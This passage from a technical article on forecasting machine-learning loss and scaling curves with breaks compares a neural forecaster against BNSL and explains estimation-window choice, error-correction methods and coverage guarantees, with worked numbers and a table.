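The new network has the lowest average error in every row, although LC-PFN comes close on the large language models. The network's advantage on the 44 language curves is uncertain. Its reported errors on the separate language datasets imply an average of about 0.022, the same as BNSL's. The team also had to devise its own rule for choosing the number of breaks in BNSL, because the code it received had none. Another rule it tried reduced BNSL's error on these curves to 0.0186, slightly below the network's 0.0194, but that average excludes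 some fits that failed.

A forecast that allows for breaks also needs reliable probabilities. The team measured the squared gap between each stated probability and the share of outcomes that matched it, so lower is better. On the large language models, the average was 0.062 for the network and 0.099 for a Bayesian version of BNSL. On the double-descent curves, it was 0.083 for the network and 0.207 for Bayesian BNSL. The network also had the lowest average on the language curves, but on the image curves a Bayesian version of the best older formula averaged 0.038, compared with 0.051 for the network.

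If the team calculated the gap for each curve separately, the comparison between methods is more informative than the figures themselves. Neighbouring points on a curve tend to fall inside or outside a predicted range together, so even a well-calibrated method would score badly when each curve is measured separately. Taken literally, 0.062 means that a typical stated probability was wrong by about 25 percentage points.

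The results depend heavily on the simulated curves used for training. When the team trained the network on simulations from one older formula, without breaks or rising segments, its error on the double-descent curves was 0.131. Adding a second formula reduced the error to 0.071, adding breaks reduced it to 0.051, and adding rising segments reduced it to 0.033. The rising segments slightly worsened the results on the language curves, which rarely rise. The team had adjusted the simulations by hand until they looked like real curves from several fields, so these tests don't show how the network would handle a curve unlike any the team had seen.

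The training procedure also limits what the network can predict. For falling curves with breaks, the program always makes the cut after the last break, so the network is never trained to predict another break in such a curve. The team chose this because they thought almost anything could happen after an unexpected break and allowing for one would make the forecasts too uncertain. The network does learn that a flat start can turn into a decline and that a rising curve will eventually fall. When given only the first falling segment of a double-descent curve, it failed to predict the rise.

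For an ordinary falling loss curve, then, the network's range makes little allowance for a new break. A developer could change this by cutting off some of the simulated curves before their breaks, at a rate like the one calculated above. The ranges would be wider, and would look too wide on every curve that did not break.

### When a break may already have happened

If a curve seems to have changed slope recently, the forecaster has to decide how much of the older data to keep. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some can reduce the forecast error compared with keeping none. The older data bias the estimate towards the old slope, but including them also averages out more noise.

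For example, suppose that each observation is a separate measurement of the slope from its own pair of models, with noise variance σ². The break shifts the true slope by δ standard deviations of that noise. The forecaster averages v measurements, of which v1 come from before the break. The expected squared error in forecasting the next measurement is

σ²·(1 + δ²·(v1/v)² + 1/v)

The first term is the noise in the next measurement, the second is the squared bias from the old data, and the third is the remaining noise in the average. The table gives this error, in multiples of σ², when four measurements follow the break.

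| Old measurements kept | Small break (δ = 0.5) | Medium break (δ = 1) | Large break (δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 2.13 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.63 | 3.31 |
| 36 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 4.27 |

Even keeping all 36 old measurements is slightly better than discarding them when the break is small, but it more than triples the error when the break is large. Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are most useful when the break is small, few observations follow it, and the noise was lower before it than after. On a training curve, lowering the learning rate makes later losses less noisy, which is a reason to discard more of the earlier ones.

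In practice the forecaster doesn't know the size or date of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several methods in 5,000 simulations of each case. Estimating the date and using only later data generally worked well after large breaks. After small breaks, it was often better to average forecasts that used data from many different starting points, without estimating a date. A method that balanced bias against variance usually did slightly worse than discarding the old data, because it relied on poor estimates of the break's date and size.

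Another approach, cross-validation, compares fits that start at different points in the data and keeps the starting point that best predicts the latest observations. Pesaran and Timmermann reserved the last quarter of the sample for this comparison and recommend at least two or three observations per coefficient for each fit. A straight line fitted to eight models would then have at most two possible starting points. The method is much better suited to a training curve, although neighbouring losses on the curve are not independent.

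A forecaster can avoid choosing a window by correcting the forecast with its recent errors. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry look for successive errors that grow and have the same sign, and treat this as evidence that the trend has changed. Their method first adjusts the level of the forecast to offset these errors, then replaces the separate adjustments with a function that describes the new trend.

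The simplest correction adds the latest error to the next forecast. Suppose the old line is known, the slope changes by 0.05 per point and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The old line's typical error is 0.14 at the second point after the break, 0.18 at the third and 0.32 at the sixth. With the correction, the error stays at 0.15 from the second point onwards, so the correction starts to help at the third point. If there was no break, the correction raises the typical error from 0.10 to 0.14, because it adds the noise in the last observation to the forecast.

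This correction always lags one step behind the new slope. Also adding the latest change in the error would remove the lag from the second point onwards, but the extra noise would raise the typical error to about 0.24. The forecaster faces the same trade-off between bias and variance when choosing a window. Both methods limit forecast errors after a break without waiting for a test to confirm it, but neither forecasts the next break.

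### What coverage on earlier curves guarantees

A forecaster can check a range by counting how often it contained the outcome on earlier curves, and this can give an exact guarantee. Suppose a method has made forecasts for 19 curves, and the forecaster sets the margin for the next one equal to the largest of the 19 errors. If the new curve is the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest and falling outside the margin. The range therefore has 95% coverage, even if the forecasting formula is wrong.

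The guarantee requires the new curve to be interchangeable with the old ones. This is doubtful when the earlier curves come from small models and the new one from a much larger model, or when the new forecast reaches further ahead. For example, Howe's first forecast window for induction heads was reliable until the learning rate changed.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to the average over all curves, not specifically to those that break. Suppose 5% of the earlier curves broke, and the range contained the outcome for 94.7% of the others but for none of those that broke. Overall coverage is still 90%, as intended. If 20% of future curves break, coverage falls to 76%.

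If none of 100 independent earlier curves had a particular kind of break, that kind probably occurs in less than about 3% of curves from the same population. A larger collection without such a break would lower this limit. Curves from a new training method or a much larger scale may belong to a different population, to which the limit does not apply.

The forecaster can make the assumption visible by reporting the probability of a break separately from the range expected without one. In the earlier example, the developer would see a forecast of 50% if the slope continues and a 42% chance that it won't. From a single wide range, the developer couldn't tell how much of the uncertainty comes from the doubtful break rate and how much from measured noise.
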